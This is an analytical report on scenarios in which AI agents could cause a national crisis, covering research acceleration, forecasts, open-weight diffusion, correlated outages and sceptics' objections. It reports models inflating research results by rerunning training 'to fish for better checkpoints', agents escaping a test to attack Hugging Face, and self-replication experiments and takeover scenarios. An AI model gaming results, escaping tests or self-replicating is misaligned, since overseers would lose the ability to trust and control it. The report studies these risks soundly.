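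METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't properly check this guess. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

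The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of ability and found it on three, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. Companies have focused on these subjects, and computers can easily check the answers.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a better way of training a model, with 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips and no internet access. Human researchers had recently published such a method, which neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slowness, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

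Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, already knew the human method and still could not fully match it. This suggests that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

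These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments even if it can't yet complete a project alone. The test covered only one invention. But as long as people must supply many of the ideas and check the results, they limit how fast research can go. For AI research to keep speeding itself up without human help, as in Clymer's story, AI must be able to do that work too.

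### Forecasts that moved back and then forward

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts to predict much faster AI progress. Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

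The main evidence for the change is METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In a simplified version of their calculation, progress is 90% faster overall and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026.

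That calculation depends on two uncertain numbers, the overall speedup and AI's share of it. METR would not be surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old speed. If AI's share stays at 80%, AI alone would make progress 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast, which could be a modest boost or a large one. Mowshowitz also expects a much faster 2027, but he relies on the same METR report, so his view isn't separate confirmation.

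Lifland and colleagues also extended several other trends, including how much of its research Anthropic has automated. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The group's forecasts have already moved a lot. In July 2025 it added a year and a half to its median forecast for when AI would outperform every human coder. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI could be behind the scenario on measured abilities and ahead on research speed, because these are different quantities, but if the lead in research speed is real, it will soon have to show up in measured abilities.

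Forecasts of capability growth also depend on the method used. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility on this evidence, but calling it the likely outcome relies heavily on one partly secret estimate from one company.

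### When a capability can no longer be recalled

Once an open-weight model has an ability, nobody can withdraw that ability. How soon open-weight models gain it depends on how far they lag behind closed ones.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

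Suppose that a closed model with a new ability comes out on 1 December 2026:

- **If the ability follows the general gap:** an open-weight model has it by about 1 March 2027.
- **If it is a hacking ability:** an open-weight model has it between about 1 June and 1 July 2027.

Until then, software companies can fix the weaknesses that the new model finds, while its developer watches for abuse. Afterwards, anyone with enough computing power to run the model can exploit any unfixed weaknesses.

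If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hacked about as well as the best public models of the time, then by the same calculation open-weight models should catch up with them in January or February 2027. If Amodei is right that a swarm could take over the internet between March and September 2027, and the models behind it were public, people could download equally capable models between September 2027 and April 2028.

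The gap is an average and may differ for any particular skill. It could also close immediately if someone stole and published a model, which is why theft matters so much in *AI 2027* and the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. But a closed model may exist for months before the public can use it, which gives its developer more time to warn others.

### Which scenarios need AI research to keep accelerating

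AI agents' time horizon is already growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months. Self-accelerating research would also shorten the doubling time as AI improves.

| Scenario | Does it need self-accelerating research? | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer's takeover | Yes | A jump to 100 times human research speed within weeks |
| *AI 2027* from March 2027 | Yes | AI that improves itself faster than people can check it |
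| Agent-4's escape in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Yes | The same fast progress as in *AI 2027* |
| Amodei's botnet by September 2027 | For the date, probably | A swarm that can keep control of very many machines |
| Rogue AIs that spread from an open-weight model | No | A model that can pay for or steal computers and avoid removal |
| A terrorist pandemic with AI's help | Not necessarily | Expert guidance, and people who can do the laboratory work |
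| Cotra's hidden rogue deployment | No | Weak security at an AI company |
| An attack through a few software suppliers | No | Some successful break-ins and slow repairs |

Only part of the *Rogue Replication Timeline* depends on fast capability growth. Its first wave needs only an open-weight model that can survive on its own. Its million rogue AIs and its pandemic depend on Agent-2, which OpenBrain built with research already running at up to twice its normal speed. Slower research would delay a similar model, but nothing in the story suggests that it would prevent one.

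Clymer's takeover scenario and the later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on AI research continuing to accelerate. If it stopped accelerating, the attack on software suppliers would hardly change, and open-weight models could still catch up with the hacking abilities that closed models already have.

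## The case that no agent needs to go rogue

In most of the scenarios so far, a swarm of agents, a gang or a government breaks the rules. But a crisis could also come from agents that do roughly what people told them. The danger would come from how heavily people depend on the agents, or from how the agents affect each other and the economy. Some of these crises could happen with little or no improvement to the AI that companies already sell.

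### One fault in many places

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI agents to schedule staff and order drugs, and that each agent fails one day in 100. If every hospital uses a different system, about ten are in trouble on a normal day, and their neighbours can take their patients. If all 1,000 share one system, they all fail on the same day, about once every 100 days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but the shared system would cause a national emergency.

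In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a fault. For this to become a crisis, many organisations must first choose the same product, usually because it is the best or the cheapest. A fault or bad update must then reach all of them before anyone notices. Finally, they must be unable to go back to doing the work by hand because the people who knew how have left.

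That last step is slow and easy to miss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take over the task, even before AI can fully replace the workers.

AI suppliers may also share more infrastructure than their customers realise. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, and *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described the overlap as unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, had a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and the services recovered within hours. Still, keeping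 a second AI supplier in reserve protects a firm only if the two suppliers don't depend on the same computers.

Such failures may be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives figures from Ookla, a company that tracks outages, for four AI apps in the United States. Days of major disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, and Claude had 39 of the 51. But Ookla counts a day as a major disruption when complaints exceed ten times that app's median for the whole period, so an app that gained users quickly would have more such days near the end even if it was no less reliable.

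### The CrowdStrike outage

The best precedent for a correlated failure is the CrowdStrike crash of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows on the computers of large organisations. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new feature expected 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The tests missed this because they accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never needed to read it. The 19 July update made the software read the 21st value, which didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

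The update was live for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). In that time it hit about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to enterprises that run critical services, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages, to a few customers first, only after the outage.

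After CrowdStrike withdrew the update, technicians still had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could monitor over the internet. The failed services included patient records, medical images and fetal monitors. About 58% of hospital services were back within six hours, but 8% were out for more than two days. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows software was online again.

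Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage directly cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. About a quarter of them, including every airline, had disruptions. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, and the figure comes from its own model. The technology site Neowin reports that Parametrix's chief executive put worldwide losses at up to $15 billion. Even $15 billion is a hundredth of the country-scale threshold for the United States ($1.5 trillion) and less than a seven-hundredth of the pandemic-scale threshold.

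How much worse would it have had to be? A rough calculation can start from the $5.4 billion:

- In one of Tully and colleagues' measurements, the median hospital organisation was offline for 5.1 hours. A week is 33 times as long, which gives $178 billion.
- If the outage had hit all of these companies instead of a quarter, the loss would be four times as large, or about $710 billion.

That is still only half of $1.5 trillion. The sum leaves out smaller firms, and costs probably grow faster once supplies run out. But many companies were down for longer than five hours, so multiplying by 33 overstates the total. A single fault would have to stop most large American companies for a week or two to reach the threshold through cost alone.

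Losing essential services for a week is a more plausible route to a crisis. A fault would have to hit most of a country's hospitals, banks or power companies, and they would have to lack both a quick repair and a way to work without computers. In July 2024 CrowdStrike had a clean version to go back to, and its customers had technicians who could restart machines. A deliberate attacker would try to remove both advantages.

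An AI model that runs on its developer's servers should be easier to repair than CrowdStrike's software, because the developer can restore last week's version for everyone without visiting customers. But this doesn't fix mistakes the agents have already made. If an agent has been entering wrong drug doses for three months, the developer can restore the old model in minutes, but someone still has to find and correct the records. A fault that stays hidden for a long time is therefore more worrying than one that stops everything at once.

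### Agents that react to each other

Buying from different suppliers protects against a shared fault, but not against agents that make each other's problems worse. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, opens with a fictional example set in July 2028. A minor bug hits a company that manages internet traffic, and its customers' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Firms switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power companies' agents impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars lose their connection and pull over, which traps ambulances. Meanwhile, trading agents working for millions of small investors try to profit from the turmoil.

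In the story, hundreds of people die and stock markets lose trillions of dollars, although each agent was "doing exactly what it's meant to". The electricity step is the weakest, because moving a task from one server to another changes where power is used but shouldn't greatly change how much the country uses. Every step also needs an agent that is allowed to act before a person approves, so a power company could stop the sequence by leaving that decision to its staff. As written, the story meets neither threshold, because the chaos lasts for days and a fall in share prices is not lost output, though a two-week blackout could meet at least one.

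### The Citrini memo

The economic version takes longer. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional memo dated June 2028, which the investment research firm published in February 2026 as "a scenario, not a prediction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that it helped push share prices down that week.

In the memo, coding agents let companies build software they used to buy. The suppliers lose income, so they cut staff and spend the savings on more AI, and soon every business with office workers does the same. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. High earners do most of the spending in the United States, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Firms then sell less and buy even more AI to protect their profits.

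By the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession. Software companies default on loans, many of which life insurers hold, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, and lenders have begun to worry about $13 trillion of mortgages.

Only the first steps can be tested by late 2026, and they seem to be happening more slowly than in the memo, where AI use becomes the default by early 2027. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 16% of US employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. That seems inconsistent with a boom in profits from replacing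 staff.

The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Amazon, Expedia and Pinterest announced AI-related job cuts in January 2026, but *AI doomsday?* (Desmarais) notes that experts find it hard to tell whether AI was the reason. Advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier in early 2026. Call centres look more like an example of the memo's mechanism, though at a pace the wider economy can absorb. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) found worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

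### The economists' replies

The figure for software engineers comes from a reply by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight's main objection is that the money companies save on employees doesn't vanish. The memo describes a company that cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that no longer reaches employees, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit. The owners will spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. Flight says the memo's argument holds only if wages collapse and the owners spend none of their money.

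That is too strong, because demand also falls if the owners merely spend less of the money than the workers did. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend or invest 60. Moving $30 million from workers to owners would then cut demand by $9 million, rather than the full $30 million. A similar shift across the whole economy could cause a recession if it happened quickly, though governments could offset some of the drop.

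Flight also argues that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies now use. That would push up its price, and firms would have no reason to replace people once AI cost more than they do. In the memo, the cost of AI instead falls every year. The two sides also disagree about new jobs. Flight points out that Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week in 1930 and was wrong because people found new things to want. CitriniResearch accepts that new technology has created new jobs for two centuries, but replies that AI could do many of the new ones too. The disagreement depends mainly on whether it could, and data from 2026 can't settle that, because agents still can't do most jobs from start to finish.

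The analyst Paul Kedrosky has raised a milder possibility, an "Engels' pause", named after a period in early industrial Britain when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Workers could go years without a share of the gains even if there were no crash.

The memo's most extreme number is labour's share of US output, which falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% four years later. By the memo's own figures, it had fallen only eight points in the previous 50 years. The ten-point drop doesn't count as lost output, even though it would be about $2.9 trillion a year at 2024 output, nearly twice the country-scale threshold. The income moves from workers to owners and, in the memo's words, "the output is still there". The crisis would meet the threshold for lost output only if the recession were deep as well as long.

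### Harms that add up

Several smaller problems might also combine. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be catastrophic. To illustrate the second claim, suppose a country has 100 emergency repair teams, and a bad software update and a wave of cyberattacks each need 80 of them for a week. The teams could deal with either problem alone in a week, but both at once would need 160 teams, so some hospitals would wait into a second week, when their fuel and supplies may have run out.

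Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives COVID-19 as a real example, because at its peak it left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. He adds that unemployment could cause unrest, disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response, and rich people could protect themselves and see little reason to act. He acknowledges that he leaves out ways one harm might reduce others, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. He doesn't estimate how much worse the interactions between harms make things. By catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, possibly over decades.

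Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expects something faster and messier. His *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) compares the coming years to the Cold War combined with the start of the First World War. In his scenario, AI companies and governments race each other, everyone is short of time, and each decision makes sense to the person making it. He lists five things that could then set off a disaster, and only the last involves a rogue agent: a war, misuse by one actor, a company becoming too powerful, a country becoming too powerful, or a rogue AI.

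If each of five stories had an independent 5% chance (an invented number), the chance of at least one happening would be 23%. This helps explain how someone can worry about the total risk without finding any single story likely. The view is also hard to test, since almost any disaster would fit it, and Hobbhahn calls the scenario "unsatisfying". He describes it as his typical picture of a catastrophe, not of the future. The scenario also depends on AI that can replace top researchers by 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Without such fast capability growth, much of the pressure disappears.

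### Sudden and gradual crises

| Scenario | How fast the harm arrives | Could it qualify within a few years? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fault | Hours | Yes, for one country, if essential services stay down for a week |
| Agents reacting to each other | Hours to days | Yes, on the same condition |
| The Citrini memo | About two years, with sudden market crashes | Yes, if output falls far enough |
| Bales's polycrisis | Years to decades | Mainly by making another crisis worse |
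| Hobbhahn's chaos | A build-up of months or years, then a sudden disaster | Yes, but only if AI advances very fast |
| Gradual disempowerment | No fixed date | No |

A crisis that starts slowly can still count. COVID-19 did its damage over several years, and a depression that took two years to develop would still be a national emergency. The Citrini memo therefore describes the kind of crisis in question, even though its early dates look too soon.

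Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the kind of crisis this report asks about. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any AI seeking power. In the milder version, people might even grow richer, so the loss wouldn't show up in deaths, output or closed services. But the same process could make a sudden crisis worse. A hospital that had spent ten years handing its work to agents would struggle much more with an outage like CrowdStrike's than hospitals did in 2024.

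## The case that these scenarios are far-fetched

Some people who defend networks for a living did not believe Amodei's warning. Their companies usually profit from customers' fear, so they have little commercial reason to play a threat down. Other sceptics accept that agents can do harm but expect institutions or defenders to adapt in time.

### An internet made of many networks

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of separate networks that run different equipment and software. A weakness in one maker's router doesn't give access to a bank's servers, so a swarm would need to break into many systems in different ways. Dhamani thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

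Dhamani is probably right about the entire internet, but the objection is weaker against a crisis in one country. The CrowdStrike outage showed that the share of machines affected is a poor guide to the harm. A swarm that got into a few shared suppliers could cause such a crisis without controlling the rest of the internet. A single country's systems are also less varied than the whole world's, and a small country may depend on one grid operator and a handful of banks.

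Variety also slows defenders down. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, points out in *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* that millions of organisations and individuals maintain the world's software, and that many devices and industrial systems may never get a fix. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that a company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to do the same work.

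Agents may also cope with variety better than older malicious software did. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which a small AI model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. The experiments didn't test whether the model could break into a device, so they address only part of Dhamani's objection.

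### The missing steps

Greg Notch, technology chief at the security company Expel, calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched". He told Sabin that people can invent "an endless amount of science-fiction plots" if they don't have to show how the idea becomes reality. Before a country loses its electricity, agents that escape a test must find machines to run on, survive attempts to remove them, get into systems the country can't do without, and keep those systems down while people try to repair them.

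Small doubts about each step add up quickly. With invented numbers for a scenario that needs five steps:

- **Each step has a 70% chance:** 0.7⁵ is about 17%.
- **Each step has a 30% chance:** 0.3⁵ is about 0.2%.

Someone who finds every step believable could therefore still overestimate the probability of the whole scenario. But the calculated probability is too low if the swarm can retry a failed step or take another route.

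Anthropic supplied some of the missing steps a month after Amodei's essay. Zhou and Freeman found that small models can already do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves to new devices, but make mistakes when they do them all in a row. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models could match them by the end of 2026.

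Outside experts were divided, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that getting a small model to run on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that improvises new ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

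Ciaran Martin's criticism is fair about damage. The experiments are about spreading, and a copy of a small model on someone's television is still a long way from closing a hospital. But another sceptic, the Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun, told Ortutay in September that an internet takeover would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Three weeks later, the experiments provided such evidence, although they didn't remove his other doubt, that the most capable models need huge data centres.

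The early steps now have better support than the later ones. The July attack showed that agents can leave a test and break into a company, even if, as one critic told Ortutay, they only did what their training rewarded. Public evidence for the later steps will always look weak, because publishing a convincing route to a national blackout would help attackers. That makes Notch's challenge hard to meet openly, but it doesn't strengthen the forecast. Evaluators could check the details in private and publish only their conclusions.

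### AI as normal technology

The most developed sceptical view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

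Their case rests on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor. Early adopters try these, and people and organisations change how they work only later. There is a big gap between a model and a useful product, and a model's test scores don't show whether the product will be useful. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

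The slow spread of technology is a strong argument against the Citrini memo and against fears that hospitals will soon depend entirely on agents. Both scenarios require organisations to hand over their work to agents, which so far is happening slowly. The argument is much weaker against fears of an attack, because a criminal gang can use agents against a hospital that has never bought any. If the hospital is slow to change, it will also be slow to fix its software, which makes an attack harder to stop.

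Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised part of their view. In September 2026 they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which covers the July attack and similar incidents. They write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still building and testing a model. Their original essay was mainly about what happens after release, but the agents in the July attack were still in a test. They also write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking because they had played down how uneven its abilities are.

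They now think agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that this justifies urgent action. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also favour more spending on control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. They argue that known methods of this kind would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though more capable agents will need better ones. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

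Kapoor and Narayanan's "continuity hypothesis" is that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless, which gives society time to react. They say it has held up. The July agents were far from causing serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

So far the evidence fits the hypothesis. But if Ajeya Cotra is right that the same agents could easily have hidden from people, the early warning was partly luck. The hypothesis would be wrong if agents caused a serious disaster with no smaller incidents of the same kind before it.

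*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), written after the release of GPT-5, told readers not to adopt the view that AI is a normal technology just because one model was disappointing. By the same reasoning, a single alarming test at OpenAI doesn't overturn a theory of how technology spreads, though several incidents at several companies are good evidence about how careful those companies are.

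### Defenders get the same tools

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives its leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He says this contradicts the scenario's own claim that even its pessimistic world will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, because a world with such medicine could also defend itself much better against an engineered disease.

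Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences by half as much again. Together that is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which Buterin rounds to 10–20 times. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so the effect on two diseases would be:

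| Disease | People infected by each case if nobody is immune (rough figure) | With an 18-fold cut | With a 10-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 15 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Original strain of COVID-19 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

Buterin writes that these measures would stop even measles from spreading, but they would not at the low end of the range. If the estimate is right and most buildings had cleaner air, that alone would stop the original strain of COVID-19 from spreading, because each infected person would infect an average of 0.75 others (3 ÷ 4) instead of 3.

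Buterin is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. If only attackers have an AI that finds flaws, they will find many, but if everyone has one, software makers can find and fix the flaws before release. Buterin expects security to favour defenders in the long run, at least for software that people's lives depend on.

The best-known reply is that people often don't build defences in advance, even when they could. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He added that even COVID-19 didn't lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

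*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, accepts that a rival with a trustworthy AI could block any particular attack. But he thinks a six-month lead could be too large for defenders to overcome, and that there may be no trustworthy AI to help them. Tom Davidson, who also commented, disagrees about the lead. He argues that an AI that wanted to take over would need years to build factories and other infrastructure, so defenders who were six months behind would still have time to respond. Another commenter, Abram Demski, points out that the most capable AIs in the scenario all work together, so people would be asking the attackers to design the defences.

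These last objections apply only to a world with superintelligent AI. For the next few years, a more important problem is that many of the defences, as Buterin admits, would be unrealistic to install quickly in today's world. He assumes that very powerful AI would speed up their installation, but a slightly better swarm in 2027 could attack long before anyone had refitted the world's buildings or replaced its old software. The argument is therefore weaker against the nearest scenarios than against the most extreme ones. It is also about extinction, and an attack that fell well short of that could still kill 10 million people.

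The first results from computer security are mixed. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then released fixes at record rates, and that by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That is what Buterin would predict. But in the same article Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and expected attacks to grow.

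In November CyberScoop reported, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap" and predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

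### What a quiet record can show

Sceptics can also point to many past alarms that came to nothing. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than ten years later. Worms and botnets have a similar history. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to 字母榜, but the internet survived and no country suffered a lasting crisis.

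No botnet has caused a national crisis in the ten years since Mirai, which rules out a very high yearly risk but not one high enough to alarm most governments. If the yearly chance had stayed at 10% throughout, ten years without a crisis would still happen 35% of the time. The yearly chance would have to be above about 26% for a ten-year run without a crisis to be less than 5% likely.

The record for AI agents is far shorter. Only five months have passed since the July attack, and even an event with a 50% chance of happening each year would not happen in a five-month period three times out of four.

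The larger problem is that the risk has probably changed. In the five-step example, raising the chance of each step from 30% to 70% makes the whole chain about 70 times as likely. Decades could pass without a disaster at 30%, and we would learn very little from them about the risk at 70%. In December 2026 the NCSC called the recent change in AI's hacking ability a "major step change". Amodei makes a similar point about earlier calls for a pause. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act as agents or carry out cyberattacks. Someone who rejected the earlier alarm but accepts the present one is at least not repeating the same warning every year.

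Some lessons from the past don't depend on how capable the attacker is. The record is good evidence of how quickly technicians restore machines and how well hospitals manage with paper records, and it is also some evidence about motives. Criminals who rent out a botnet need the internet to keep working, and the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, though highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This is somewhat reassuring about criminals, but less so about governments at war, and hardly at all about rogue agents, which have no such business to protect.

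### "Never" and "not yet"

People who reject one scenario often accept another. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil dismisses stories in which AI kills everyone, because they depend on agents working seamlessly, and real agents make mistakes all the time. But in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, O'Neil (2026) writes that AI companies have built a tool that can take down the internet, and modern life with it. O'Neil is more worried about a pandemic-scale crisis than most of the experts Sabin interviewed.

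| Sceptic | What they doubt | Is it the possibility or the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Dhamani | A takeover of the entire internet | The possibility, but only of that version |
| Notch | That anyone has shown how a swarm would do it | Neither directly, since the complaint is about missing evidence |
| Thickstun | An internet takeover "anytime soon" | The date |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Sudden harm without earlier warnings | The possibility of that pattern, though not of serious cyberattacks |
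| Buterin | An easy victory for the leading AI, and superhuman AI by 2027 | Both, but for extinction |
| O'Neil | Extinction | The possibility, though not of losing the internet |

None of them argues that agents could never cause a country-scale crisis. Dhamani's objection comes closest, but it does not rule out an attack on a few suppliers.

Doubts about the date matter a great deal for a question about the next few years, but only large ones could settle it. If the wait turned out to be five times as long as Amodei's 6–12 months, the window would run from March 2029 to September 2031.

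## The least that a crisis must assume

Most warnings about AI agents are detailed scenarios, which can be wrong about the year, the company or China's role and still be right about the danger. It is fairer to judge each scenario by only what must be true for agents to disable a country's services, cost it 5% of its annual output, or do worse.

### Six conditions

Between them, the scenarios draw on six conditions:

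1. The agents are competent enough for the harmful task.
2. At least one copy is running that nobody can, or will, switch off in time.
3. There is a harmful objective, whether a person's or the agents' own.
4. The agents have the means to keep running, such as money, stolen accounts or hijacked computers.
5. They have access to something a country depends on.
6. People respond too slowly to contain the damage.

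The first condition requires skill at only one task. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls such skills "crucial capabilities" and gives cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation as examples. The level of skill needed depends on how well the target is defended. An agent that could shut down a hospital running ten-year-old software might fail against one that installs its updates, so a country can make this condition easier to meet just by neglecting its defences.

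Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, and owners may choose to leave a dangerous system on even when they could switch it off. According to Sotala, people might even deliberately release a powerful AI for profit, to commit crimes, out of ethical conviction, because they trust it to be safe, or out of desperation. An AI that only gives advice could also end up in charge if its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

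Ability and objective should be listed as separate assumptions because one can develop without the other. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes the threat of people releasing self-copying agents from that of agents copying themselves on their own initiative. It cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents' scores for self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no agent tried to self-replicate spontaneously.

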